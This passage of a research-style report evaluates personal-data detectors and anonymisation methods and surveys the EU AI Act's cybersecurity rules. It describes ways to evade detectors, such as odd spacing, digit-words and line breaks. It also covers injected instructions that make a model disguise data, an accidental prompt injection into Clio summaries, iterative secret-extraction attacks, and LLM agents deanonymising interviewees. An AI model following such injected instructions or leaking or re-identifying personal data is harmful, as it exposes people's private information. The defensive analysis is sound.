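| Doubled: 4, 1, 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 1 | 8, 2, 2, 6, 1, 5, 9, 2 | 35 |
| Unchanged: 4, 7, 2, 4, 6, 8, 1, 3 | 4, 7, 2, 4, 6, 8, 1, 3 | 35 |

The total is 70, so the number passes. If the support worker had typed 4 instead of 3 at the end, the total would be 71 and the number would fail. Presidio assigns its maximum score, 1.0, to a card number that passes and discards one that fails. A real card number with one mistyped digit therefore stays in the text, even though the other 15 digits are correct.

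Passing the check doesn't prove that a number belongs to a card, because one in ten random strings of digits will pass. Suppose a log contains ten card numbers and 1,000 order numbers that match the card pattern. About 100 of the order numbers will also pass, so only about 9% of the items with a score of 1.0 will be cards. Microsoft's compliance product Purview also requires numbers to pass the Luhn test, but makes an exception for reserved numbers that banks use for testing (Microsoft, *Credit card number*).

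Names have no check digit for a detector to test. A list of known names would miss rare ones and flag ordinary words such as "May" and "Brown", so a detector has to rely on how a word looks and the words around it. Both change when people write carelessly.

### Where the scores come from

A developer chose the score that Microsoft Presidio assigns to each pattern. In the *Presidio Analyzer API Reference*, the recogniser for India's tax number, the PAN, has three patterns. A match with the strictest scores 0.5. A looser pattern scores 0.1, and the loosest, which matches many ten-character strings of letters and digits, scores 0.01.

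Words near a match can raise its score. Microsoft Presidio's *Example 6*, a tutorial, builds a recogniser for US zip codes that matches any five digits and starts at 0.01. If "zip" or "zipcode" appears nearby, Presidio adds 0.35 and then raises the result to 0.4 if it is still lower. With *s* as the original score, the new score is

$$s' = \min\big(1,\ \max(s+0.35,\ 0.4)\big)$$

The zip code's score therefore goes from 0.01 to 0.4, and the score of a PAN that matches the strictest pattern would go from 0.5 to 0.85. An application can also supply a context word that isn't in the text, such as the column's heading when it scans a spreadsheet.

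Presidio then drops every item that scores below a threshold. The default is 0, which keeps even the weakest matches, but products that use Presidio choose their own. NVIDIA's toolkit defaults to 0.2 and shows 0.6 in an example, while the code-review service CodeRabbit uses 0.35. The zip code with a context word would be kept at 0.2 and 0.35 but not at 0.6, and without the context word it would be dropped at all three.

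These scores are not comparable across types of item. The card's 1.0 means a sum was divisible by 10, and the zip code's 0.4 is a minimum a developer picked. spaCy provides no confidence scores, so Presidio assigns a preset score to the names spaCy finds. Nobody has calibrated these numbers against each other, so a tax number scoring 0.85 may be more or less likely to be real than a name with the same score. Raising a single threshold for everything mostly removes whole types instead of the least likely matches. An operator would do better to choose a threshold for each type after testing it on the application's own text.

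Lowering the score threshold recovers only items that some recogniser matched. If Presidio finds no match for a name, the name has no score, so an application that sends items with doubtful scores to a reviewer will never send that name.

### Seven kinds of messy text

Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested all three designs on careless writing. They used Presidio, spaCy's large English model and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open generative model with three billion parameters. They gave Qwen instructions but no worked examples. A program generated the test texts by filling hand-written templates with made-up names and numbers, so the researchers knew what each detector should find. The clean set had 100 texts containing 350 items to find, and the messy set had 560 texts containing 2,330.

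The messy texts covered seven kinds of variation:

- run-on text with no punctuation
- casual conversation
- abbreviations and shorthand
- misspellings
- two languages in one sentence
- many types of personal data packed together
- words that could belong to more than one type, such as a manager called Alexa who works at Amazon

The table gives the detection rate on the clean set, then on the messy set.

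| Item | spaCy | Presidio | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 97% / 95% | 97% / 95% | 73% / 78% |
| Places | 73% / 46% | 73% / 46% | 94% / 47% |
| Email addresses | not tested | 100% / 95% | 100% / 94% |
| Phone numbers | not tested | 80% / 76% | 100% / 100% |
| Card numbers | not tested | 90% / 70% | 100% / 54% |
| US social security numbers | not tested | 100% / 100% | 100% / 92% |

Presidio and spaCy have identical results for names and places because Presidio gets both from spaCy. Messy text hardly affected the detection of names, and Qwen even found slightly more of them. Detection of places fell further, and all three systems missed more than half of them.

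Zafar and Nowaczyk report results for each kind of variation as F1 scores.

| Messy text | spaCy | Presidio | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Two languages | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Run-on text | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Casual conversation | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Qwen also led on words that could belong to more than one type, scoring 0.79 to Presidio's 0.72. The comparison is unfair to spaCy because the researchers scored each system only on the types it fully supports. For spaCy, these were names and places, so about half of its items were places, the hardest type.

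When text lacked punctuation, spaCy often treated the words after a person's name, such as a date of birth, as part of the name. Presidio missed items whose format fell outside its patterns, such as phone numbers with extensions or oddly spaced card numbers. It caught every date of birth in the messy set, but only 49% of its date-of-birth labels were correct.

Qwen often found an item but gave it the wrong type. It labelled many card numbers as social security numbers and included the town in the street address. In 14 of the 560 messy texts, its output was too badly formed for the program to extract anything.

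The researchers counted a wrong label as a miss, and they conclude that even Qwen, which had the best overall score, would leave 21.3% of the items unredacted. That figure is too high for an application that removes addresses, card numbers and social security numbers alike, since it would remove a card number even if the detector labeled it a social security number. But the test also gave a detector full credit for finding any part of an item, so it would count a name as found even if an application removed "Marta" and left "Lindqvist" in the note.

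The program invented town names such as Kellieborough, which may also have made the test harder than real text. The invented names can't explain Qwen's decline, since Qwen found 94% of them in tidy text.

Zafar and Nowaczyk suggest running all three designs together, so that an item stays in the text only if all of them miss it. They did not test this combination. It should help with card numbers if Presidio and Qwen miss different ones. It would help less with names, because Presidio and spaCy share a recogniser. It would also produce the false alarms of all three.

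### Identifiers from many countries

In *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models*, Singh and Narayanan (2025) tested 16 types of identifier, a wider range that included passport numbers, vehicle registrations and payment IDs from several countries, such as India, the UK and the US. They compared Presidio with two downloadable models, Piiranha (about 300,000 downloads) and StarPII (about 580,000). StarPII was trained to find personal data in program code, so it is at a disadvantage on ordinary prose.

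GPT-4o-mini wrote a short text around each sample item. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of texts that did not contain the item, which left about 17,000. In half of the conditions, the texts named the type of item ("delivered to zip code 209011" rather than "delivered to 209011"). The table gives the share of texts in which each detector found no personal data.

| Text | Piiranha | Presidio | StarPII |
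|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, type named | 22% | 3% | 54% |
| Basic, type not named | 39% | 12% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, type named | 35% | 9% | 71% |
| Ambiguous, type not named | 56% | 21% | 98% |
| Adversarial, type named | 19% | 4% | 69% |
| Adversarial, type not named | 24% | 7% | 81% |

Naming the type helped all three detectors, but the figures overstate how well they did. Most texts contained personal data besides the sample item, and a detector that flagged anything in the text, even by mistake, was not counted as missing the item. When Presidio flagged the sample item, it mislabeled it in 82 to 92% of cases, depending on the kind of text. Some of these errors were unavoidable because Presidio has no category for Indian payment IDs, which look like email addresses. An application that masks everything Presidio finds would still have masked the mislabeled items.

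Presidio did worst on card numbers, finding nothing in 18% of those texts. Singh and Narayanan suspect that detectors learned too narrow a range of card formats. Another possible cause is that Presidio is designed to discard card numbers that fail the Luhn checksum. Language models made up many of the sample items, and a made-up card number has only about a one in ten chance of passing.

### Names that resemble something else

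In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected more than 12,000 real surnames that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. Adomite, for example, is one letter away from the mineral adamite. The researchers put each surname into five two-sentence texts that would make sense with either a person or a thing, such as a report of finding traces of Adomite at a work site. For comparison, they used 200 popular American first names.

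The table gives detection rates for two of the 12 language models tested and for both specialised detectors, the open-source Flair and the commercial PrivateAI.

| Detector | Popular names | All ambiguous names | Mineral-like names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6% | 86% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 97.4% | 72% | 12% |
| Flair | 96.5% | 83% | 41% |
| PrivateAI | 99.5% | 72% | 18% |

The larger GPT-5 did worse than GPT-5-mini. For at least 10% of the ambiguous names, most models recognised the name in some texts but missed it in others, so an application that relies on them could redact a name in one paragraph and leave it visible in the next.

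People also found the texts hard. In a survey of 204 untrained volunteers, respondents classified 66% of the ambiguous names as people, compared with 97% of ordinary names. They also mistook 40% of places, minerals and other things for people. The survey concentrated on names that the models often got wrong, so these rates are not directly comparable with the models' results. They do suggest that many of the texts contain little evidence that a name refers to a person rather than a thing, though a privacy tool should arguably flag such names anyway.

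These models are no longer current, and the gap has narrowed. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, which Pham and colleagues tested after their paper's acceptance, found 92 to 93% of the ambiguous names. Adding a very similar example to the prompt also raised the older Gemini 2.5 Flash from 78% to 95%, but a developer would have to know about the weakness to write such an example.

Pham and colleagues then tested prompts from Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to summarise how people use its Claude models. The prompts tell the summarising model to leave out names. In the test, users asked a chatbot to paraphrase a text, and some also asked it to keep an unusual name exactly as written. The summarising model sometimes followed this request, although it was meant for the chatbot. When users added the request, the share of summaries that contained the name rose from 3.9% to 18.2% for ambiguous names and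 stayed at 7.6% for popular ones.

This is an accidental prompt injection, and search patterns aren't vulnerable to it because they don't follow instructions. Clio later groups the summaries and checks them for privacy, so many of these names would probably not appear in its final reports. But the privacy check was also less strict with ambiguous names. It scores summaries from 1 (identifiable) to 5 (not identifiable), and Clio removes only those below 3. Summaries that leaked a mineral-like name averaged 3.35.

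### Careless users and determined ones

Most of these tests measure how much personal data gets past a detector by accident. They vary the text in ways that ordinary users might, or use real names that are hard to detect, and then average the results. If a detector catches 95% of email addresses but always misses one way of writing them, an attacker who finds that format can get every address in a customer list past the detector. The detection rates above therefore don't measure how much data an attacker could get through by hiding it on purpose.

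The texts that Singh and Narayanan call adversarial come closest to an attack, since they include look-alike characters and misleading context. But by the standards of the injection tests they were static attacks, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them without seeing the detectors' output and nobody revised the ones the detectors caught. They also seem to have been weak, since Presidio found nothing in 4 to 7% of them, about the same as the 3 to 12% for basic texts.

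### What each kind of mistake costs

Once a missed card number has reached an outside service, the operator can't reliably get it back. The customer may lose money, and the company may have broken data protection law. Small miss rates also add up within a document. Suppose a detector finds 95% of names and a complaint letter mentions five people. If misses are independent, the detector finds all five names with probability $0.95^5$, or about 77%, so nearly a quarter of such letters would still name somebody.

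Redacting too much makes the text less useful. Without the customer's name, phone number and card number, the chatbot could still draft a polite reply, but it couldn't look up her account. A detector that removes every date from a medical record may hide when a patient started a treatment. Cisco's *Tune PII false positives* warns operators about false alarms from test card numbers, addresses in sales templates and public sample data.

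Because misses usually matter more, Microsoft Presidio's *Evaluating PII detection with Presidio* recommends the F2 score, which gives the detection rate more weight than F1 does. With *P* as the share of flagged items that are correct and *R* as the detection rate, it is

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

On the messy texts in *Mind the Gap*, Presidio had a precision of 0.744 and a recall of 0.780, while Qwen had 0.920 and 0.787. Qwen's advantage came mostly from raising fewer false alarms. It led by 0.85 to 0.76 on F1, which weights precision and recall equally, but only by 0.81 to 0.77 on F2, which gives recall more weight. Both scores count every item equally, so missing the name of a town lowers them as much as missing a card number.

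## Personal data hidden or recovered on purpose

Most tests of personal-data detectors measure what gets through by accident. OpenAI also tried some deliberately confusing text on Privacy Filter, a small detector that anyone can download and run on a laptop. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, August 2026) reports the results.

### How Privacy Filter labels text

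Privacy Filter reads a text once and gives each token 33 scores. One score is for text to leave alone. The other 32 cover eight categories, each with four labels that mark a token as the first, middle, last or only one in an item. The categories are names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, dates, web addresses, account numbers (including card numbers) and secrets such as passwords. No category covers a person's job, employer or illness.

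Choosing the best label for each token separately could produce impossible results, such as the end of a name with no beginning. The detector instead uses the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the best-scoring sequence of labels that follows the rules. In simplified form, the score of a sequence $y_1,\dots,y_T$ is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t(y_t) + \sum_{t=2}^{T} b(y_{t-1},y_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the score of a label at token *t*, and *b* is a bonus or penalty for moving from one label to the next. Operators can adjust six of the *b* values to set the detector's operating point, which is its balance between missed items and false alarms.

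Suppose the detector gives "Marta" a 61% chance of being background and a 37% chance of starting a name. It gives "Lindqvist" a 67% chance of being background and a 30% chance of ending a name. Adding the natural logarithms gives −0.89 for leaving both words alone and −2.20 for labelling them as a name. The first total is higher, so the name stays in the text. A bonus of 1.5 for starting an item raises the second total to −0.70, and the detector removes the name.

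On PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic multilingual dataset, Privacy Filter caught 98.0% of personal-data tokens with a precision of 94.0%. Precision rose to 96.8% after the team corrected the dataset's labels. This correction could only help the detector, because the team reviewed unlabelled items that the detector had flagged but made no similar correction for items it had missed.

The detector did worse on less familiar text. On SPY, a dataset of invented medical and legal questions, it caught 79.5% of the personal-data tokens. Its precision was only 41.4%, partly because SPY labels only the data of the person asking. Training on a tenth of SPY's examples raised both figures to about 96%. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026), an independent test on 32 datasets, also found large drops in performance on unfamiliar text and the most trouble with names.

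The detector relies heavily on nearby words. It caught 86.3% of items that came right after a phrase such as "my home number is", but 58.4% of items that stood alone. For phone numbers, the rate fell from 91.9% to 31.8%. An employee who pastes a bare column of phone numbers from a spreadsheet might get most of them past the detector without trying to.

Recall also fell when the explanation was far from the item, for instance when a writer gave an account number a code word and revealed the number much later. De Bourcy and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few examples of this. Each of the model's eight layers lets a token use the 128 tokens on either side, so information can travel at most 1,024 tokens, and more training examples could not help beyond that distance.

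### Confusing categories and unusual formats

For the adversarial tests, the team used language models to write sentences containing personal data. In one set, the sentences mislabel the data, for example by presenting an account number as a series of dice rolls. In the others, the data is in an unusual format.

| Test | Examples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| False category | 178 | 72.8% | 68.7% |
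| Unusual spacing | 270 | 69.9% | 63.1% |
| Digits written as words | 156 | 71.5% | 67.4% |
| Phonetic alphabet | 115 | 27.3% | 69.4% |
| Line breaks inside the item | 219 | 45.3% | 81.2% |
| Look-alike characters | 247 | 82.4% | 90.7% |
| Emoji in place of a symbol | 31 | 90.6% | 93.5% |
| Very short names | 24 | 88.5% | 95.8% |
| Emoji in place of a word | 46 | 94.9% | 96.2% |
| Separators written as words | 85 | 56.1% | 97.6% |

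The model card gives no results for the same items in their usual format, so the table can't show how much each format lowers recall. The closest comparison is the test with an explanatory phrase before each item. Recall there was 86.3% in one table of the card and 95.6% in another, apparently for the same 1,181 English examples. Compared with either figure, the detector did clearly worse on false categories, unusual spacing, digits written as words and the phonetic alphabet. It handled look-alike characters well, though these cause trouble for search patterns.

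The low precision for some formats doesn't necessarily help someone hide data. The phonetic alphabet includes words such as "Charlie" and "Oscar", which the detector labelled as names. When line breaks split a personal web page's address, the detector labelled the parts containing the owner's name as a person. That counts as an error, but an application that masks every category would still remove the part that identifies the owner.

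These attacks were static, because the team compiled the formats beforehand and no attacker revised an item after seeing the detector's output. Someone with their own copy of Privacy Filter could try several formats on each item and keep one that worked. If misses were independent across formats, the detector would catch about 35% of items in all three of the spacing, digit-word and line-break formats (0.631 × 0.674 × 0.812), and the other 65% would get through in at least one. Misses probably aren't independent, and the recall figures mix several types of item, so this only roughly illustrates how much an attacker gains by choosing the format.

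Normalising text before checking it can remove some disguises. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a guard for assistants that can see a user's screen, reports that this step exposed a password written with look-alike characters and a number with separators between its digits, but it tested only one handmade example of each. Normalisation works only for changes that the developer thought of.

### Who would hide personal data

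An employee who wants to take a customer list to a new job might paste it into an outside service in a form that the company's detector doesn't recognise. Access controls don't help if the employee is allowed to open the list. The employee also chooses the format, can practise on a copy of the detector, and knows how to recover the original text.

An attacker outside the company can make the protected model disguise personal data by injecting an instruction to restate the data in another form before putting it in an answer, a link or a tool call. The attack works only if the model follows the instruction and converts the data accurately, which weaker models may fail to do.

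An attacker has more freedom in disguising personal data than in disguising a prompt injection, because the data only has to make sense to its recipient, who may have agreed on a code with the sender. An injection still has to make sense to the protected model. If the sender encrypts the data, a detector can recognize that the text looks random but can't tell whose data it contains. Privacy Filter sometimes mistakes harmless random-looking strings for secrets, so it might flag some encrypted text by chance. An operator worried about such senders needs to limit where data can go and how much can leave.

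### Recognising a name and matching it

In *PiMRef*, Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2026) measured how altered text affects two ways of finding names. PiMRef is a phishing detector that compares the organisation named as an email's sender with the address it was sent from. A recogniser finds the words that name the organisation, and a second model then matches them with a list of known organisations.

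The changes barely affected the recogniser. Inserting a word before the name reduced the share of names it found from 89% to 87%. Deleting, replacing, swapping or repeating characters in the name left that share unchanged or raised it by one percentage point. The changes affected matching much more. With an ordinary BERT encoder, the share of names matched correctly fell from 100% to between 15% and 22%. With CharacterBERT, which processes individual letters, it stayed between 73% and 92%.

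The recogniser probably held up because it could still use the rest of the email, and because its developers had trained it on misspelled names. The matcher used only the altered name. The lack of surrounding text also explains why Privacy Filter does so badly on bare phone numbers. Misspellings are therefore likely to cause more trouble for a company that searches for its customers' names with a fixed list than for one that uses a trained recogniser.

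These results may be too optimistic for personal data in general. PiMRef looks for organisations that senders claim to represent, and the edits were standard, not tailored to its recogniser. The victim of a phishing email must also be able to read the name, so the sender can't disguise it as thoroughly as someone smuggling out records could.

### Checking for a secret already known

Detection is much easier when the operator knows exactly which text must not leak. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested nine configurations in April, from no defence to all defences combined. Most of the researchers work at Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and they recommend the company's product in the paper.

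An assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Pro had three secrets in its instructions: a login token, a database ID and an escalation code. A second program, also using Gemini, tried to extract them by sending ten messages in each round. It kept the five most successful, revised them based on the assistant's responses, and tried new strategies when it got stuck. Gemini's safety filters were turned off for both.

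The defences that relied on the assistant's own judgment or screened the attacker's messages all broke within 300 rounds. Input screening, which combined search patterns with a language model, lasted 39 rounds. Repeating the security rules at the start and end of the prompt worked longest, for 277 rounds. Scores stayed near zero for most of that time and then jumped in a single round, so a test of 25 rounds would have been misleading.

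The exception was an output check in ordinary application code, which blocked any response containing a piece of the assistant's instructions. Nothing leaked in 500 rounds. The team repeated the test three times with the check alone and three times with it added to the other defences, again with no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, but six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000, so the figure may refer to each configuration.

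But the way leaks were counted almost guaranteed this result. A response counted as a leak only if it contained a secret, the assistant's name or at least seven consecutive words of the instructions. The check searched for pieces of the same instructions, so it should have blocked nearly anything that would have counted. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoded or reworded secrets would escape both the check and the scoring. An injected instruction could therefore have made the model reveal a secret in different words without the leak appearing in the results.

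The check is still useful because it stops verbatim leaks however persuasive the attacker is. It also rarely raises a false alarm when the secret is a random token. There are about 7 × 10³⁵ possible strings of 20 letters and digits, so a harmless answer will practically never contain that particular one. The operator can also search for the token's most common encodings, though no list will cover every way of restating it.

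A general personal-data detector has no such list, because it has to find the data of people the operator doesn't know in advance. A company that only needs to protect its own customers can search for their exact account numbers, but names are less reliable because many people share them and misspelled names may not match. Deep and colleagues give simpler advice for passwords and similar secrets, which is to keep them out of the prompt where possible and let separate code use them.

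### Finding someone whose name is gone

An invented biography might read, "Ingrid Solheim taught chemistry at a secondary school in Varnes from 2011 to 2018, then left to open a cheese dairy." A detector that removes her name has found the only direct identifier. Each remaining detail applies to many people, but few people share all of them.

Suppose Varnes has 20,000 adults. If one in 100 teaches at a secondary school, one in 20 of those teaches chemistry, and one in ten of those left in 2018, the expected number of matches is

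$$20{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{10} = 1$$

The dairy would settle any remaining doubt. Removing the town and dates as well would make the search harder, but a newspaper profile of a chemistry teacher who became a cheesemaker may still be easy to find.

People have known for decades that a few personal details can be enough to identify someone. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and sex together could identify 87% of the US population. They argue that most anonymous writers were safe in practice because identifying them took a skilled person hours, and that language models have removed this protection by making the work cheap.

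The test used 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

These users had published their identities, so they were probably less careful than people who want to stay anonymous. The researchers expect the 67% to be too high for ordinary accounts, but think the rate of wrong guesses would apply to them too.

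They also tried the agent on real interviews from which Anthropic had removed some identifying details before publication. It appeared to identify nine of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. Nobody could confirm these matches with certainty, because no list of the interviewees' names has been published.

### Interviews with known answers

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 interviews about real people so that the correct answers would be known. They started with people who had answered questions publicly on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. A language model turned facts from those pages into interviews about using AI at work. Reviewers then removed names and other direct identifiers. In a test, 30 participants could not tell these interviews from real ones.

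The attackers could make up to ten web searches per interview and received no results from the Reddit forum. The five best configurations each identified 47 to 48% of the people. Three open models identified 15 to 28% without any search, presumably because their training data included information about those people. Blocking web access would therefore not fully protect someone with a public profile.

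An attacker could also use the confidence ratings to tell which guesses to trust and avoid wasting time on the wrong person. Six of the configurations were right in only 18 to 45% of all their guesses, but in 89 to 97% of those they marked as high confidence.

The team then tried several protections on 143 interviews in which at least one attacker had identified the person interviewed. The table shows the share of people identified, both as an average over 12 attackers and separately for two of the strongest.

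| Protection | Average | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Terra, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1% | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Presidio | 62.0% | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 45.9% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Redaction trained on earlier attacks | 35.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| Some true details replaced with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% | 46.2% |
| Attacking model told to protect privacy | 21.6% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

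After Presidio processed these interviews, at least one attacker still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Reviewers had already removed the direct identifiers, so Presidio had little to find and changed only 0.42% of the characters. Most of what identified people was ordinary wording, such as a role combined with a project and a period of time.

False details worked better, but some attackers noticed the contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors and relied on the details that were still true. False details also make the interview less useful to an honest reader and can lead an attacker to the wrong person.

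The privacy instruction gave the lowest average but is the weakest protection against a determined attacker, who can leave it out when running an open model. In 37% of the cases where models obeyed and withheld the name, they had already found it during their searches.

None of these percentages estimates the risk to the general public, because everyone in the test had an online profile that matched their interview. Wen and Li examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and found matches they considered verified for 43 of them, or 3.4%.

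### Anonymisation tested with web search

The best evidence for a defence comes from a related team's paper, *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026). The team selected 53 real Anthropic interviews in which an earlier attack had found a verifiable match, anonymised each in several ways, and gave the anonymised versions to three models with web search.

AURA first uses a model with web search to look for details that might identify the person. It adds these to a standard list of eight attributes, such as age, location and occupation. A language model then repeatedly guesses the attributes from the text and rewrites whatever gave them away, until it can no longer guess them or reaches a limit. Comparing the result with the original shows which passages are risky.

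AURA then returns to the original and replaces only those passages. It generates several versions, rejects those that are still too specific where possible, and picks the one that reveals least about the person. If two versions are equally private, it keeps the more informative one. In the biography, it might replace the cheese dairy with a small food business and the exact dates with "for several years".

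The table shows how many people GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash identified, in that order. The last column shows the share of 4,758 pieces of information that a separate model could recover from the rewritten text. Each piece links a fact about the interviewee with something they said.

| Method | People identified, of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 / 40 / 27 | 95.6% |
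| One rewrite, detailed prompt | 24 / 33 / 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short prompt | 12 / 18 / 11 | 87.0% |
| Earlier language-model anonymiser | 11 / 12 / 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight attributes only (GPT-4.1) | 8 / 14 / 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, with added attributes (Qwen3.5-35B) | 2 / 7 / 2 | 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, ε = 10 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.0% |

AURA improved privacy most by looking for details specific to each person. When it looked only for the eight standard attributes, it protected people about as well as the earlier anonymiser. But even the best version lost nearly a quarter of the information that researchers might want from the interviews.

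The random replacement method in the last row uses differential privacy, which limits how much the output can reveal about the input. For any two possible original words *w* and *w′*, and any replacement *o*, it guarantees that

$$P(o \mid w) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(o \mid w')$$

A small ε makes it hard to infer the original word. But at ε = 10, one word can still be about 22,000 times as likely as another to produce a given replacement, so the formal guarantee is very weak. The attackers failed because the text had become useless (0.0% in the last column). At ε = 140, the judge could recover 59.3% of the information, but the attackers again identified four to ten people.

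*Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) reports a similar pattern for companies instead of people. GPT-4o-mini could still name 66.88% of the firms in a set of transcripts after a program had masked the entities it recognised, but only 9.04% when a language model had anonymised the transcripts instead.

AURA's result is encouraging but rests on few cases. Seven identifications out of 53 are consistent with a true identification rate from about 6 to 25%. AURA also gives no formal guarantee, and its first step sends the original interview to a model that searches the web, so the operator has to trust whoever runs that model.

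The attackers chose their own searches and could follow up on what they found, but nobody redesigned the attack after studying AURA. An attacker who knew that AURA makes details vaguer could, for example, search for more specific versions of them. The AgentDoxx experiment did not include AURA, so it is unclear how well AURA would withstand the stronger attackers used there.

Those attackers are improving quickly. GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, used web search to identify 42.0% of the people in the 143 AgentDoxx interviews when the text had no added protection. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95.1% at its highest reasoning effort. An operator can replace an injection detector when a better attack appears, but can't recall an interview that people have already downloaded. Anonymised text that withstands today's models may therefore identify someone later.

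## Cybersecurity duties in the EU AI Act

Companies that sell AI systems mostly decide for themselves how thoroughly to test a detector. The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation with stricter rules for systems that could do more harm, will limit that freedom for some of them. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose, and to resist people who try to manipulate them. It doesn't mention prompt injection or detectors, and it sets no minimum detection rate. An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies to personal data.

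### Which systems the duties cover, and from when

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law regulates, such as a medical device, or because its provider intends it for an area listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education, law enforcement or recruitment. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that Article 16(a) makes the provider responsible for complying with Article 15. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system, has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring how the system works.

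Email assistants and browser agents are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but a general assistant can still be high-risk if people could use it for a listed purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines on this point that the European Commission published in May 2026. Under the draft, the provider of a general-purpose system has to exclude high-risk uses explicitly in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. Excluding them doesn't help if the provider's other material indicates that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. An office assistant advertised as good at sorting job applications could therefore be high-risk even if its terms forbid that use.

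A detector sold on its own will rarely be high-risk under the Act. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act regulates systems and general-purpose models but has no separate rules for models trained for a single task, such as classification. A provider that builds a detector into a high-risk system is responsible for how well the detector works there.

The duties don't apply yet. An amendment, the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. High-risk systems in regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Some recent papers still give the old dates, including *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026).

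The Omnibus also clarifies a grace period in Article 111(2), according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A system that private companies already use when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether replacing a detector would count as such a change. If it did, providers would have a reason to keep outdated detectors.

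### What the article requires

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page deals with accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Text that changes a chatbot's behaviour can fall under paragraph 4 if it does so by accident, like the release notes that made Willison's chatbot answer as a gerbil, or under paragraph 5 if someone planted it in a web page as an attack.

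It is less clear whether paragraph 5 covers direct injections, because the person typing is often an authorised user and not a third party. Nolte and colleagues think jailbreaks belong under cybersecurity rather than robustness, which suggests a broad reading. The paragraph more clearly covers indirect injections, since the author of a malicious email has no authority over the assistant that reads it.

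Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of protection, and Nolte and colleagues explain how other articles help define that word. Providers must take account of the system's intended purpose and the state of the art (Article 8), and some risk may remain if it is acceptable (Article 9). Nobody can anticipate every attack, and attackers keep adapting, so the law doesn't require a detector that stops everything. But the state of the art includes knowledge of how defences fail. Adaptive attackers have got past well-known detectors in tests, so a provider could hardly argue that it had no reason to expect this.

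The Act seems to require slightly less resilience to attacks than to accidents. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to accidents, while paragraph 5 requires them only to be "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest this is because providers have less control over attackers than over their own errors. That is reasonable for the attack itself, but providers usually control how much damage a successful attack can do, for example by deciding which tools an agent has.

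Paragraph 4 requires technical and organisational measures, but paragraph 5 requires only technical ones. Sending doubtful texts to a trained reviewer is at least partly an organisational measure, so paragraph 5 may not require it. A provider can still include this review in the instructions for use, and Article 26 then requires the deployer to take technical and organisational measures to follow the instructions.

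Providers must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions. Article 13 extends this to robustness and cybersecurity, including their limitations, according to *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024). But the Act leaves the choice of metric to the provider, and a bad choice can hide the fact that a detector is useless. Suppose 20 of 1,000 CVs contain hidden instructions and a detector flags none. It has classified 980 CVs correctly, so the provider could truthfully declare 98% accuracy.

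Nolte and colleagues warn that a system may look more robust under some accuracy metrics than others, and they call for research on "robustness hacking", which means deliberately choosing a metric that makes a system look more robust. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, which might make this harder. It mentions accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity, although it also covers "any other relevant performance metrics".

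### Whether prompt injection is on the list of attacks

Paragraph 5 lists five threats that a provider's technical measures have to address "where appropriate":

- data poisoning, which is tampering with the training data
- model poisoning, which is tampering with pre-trained components
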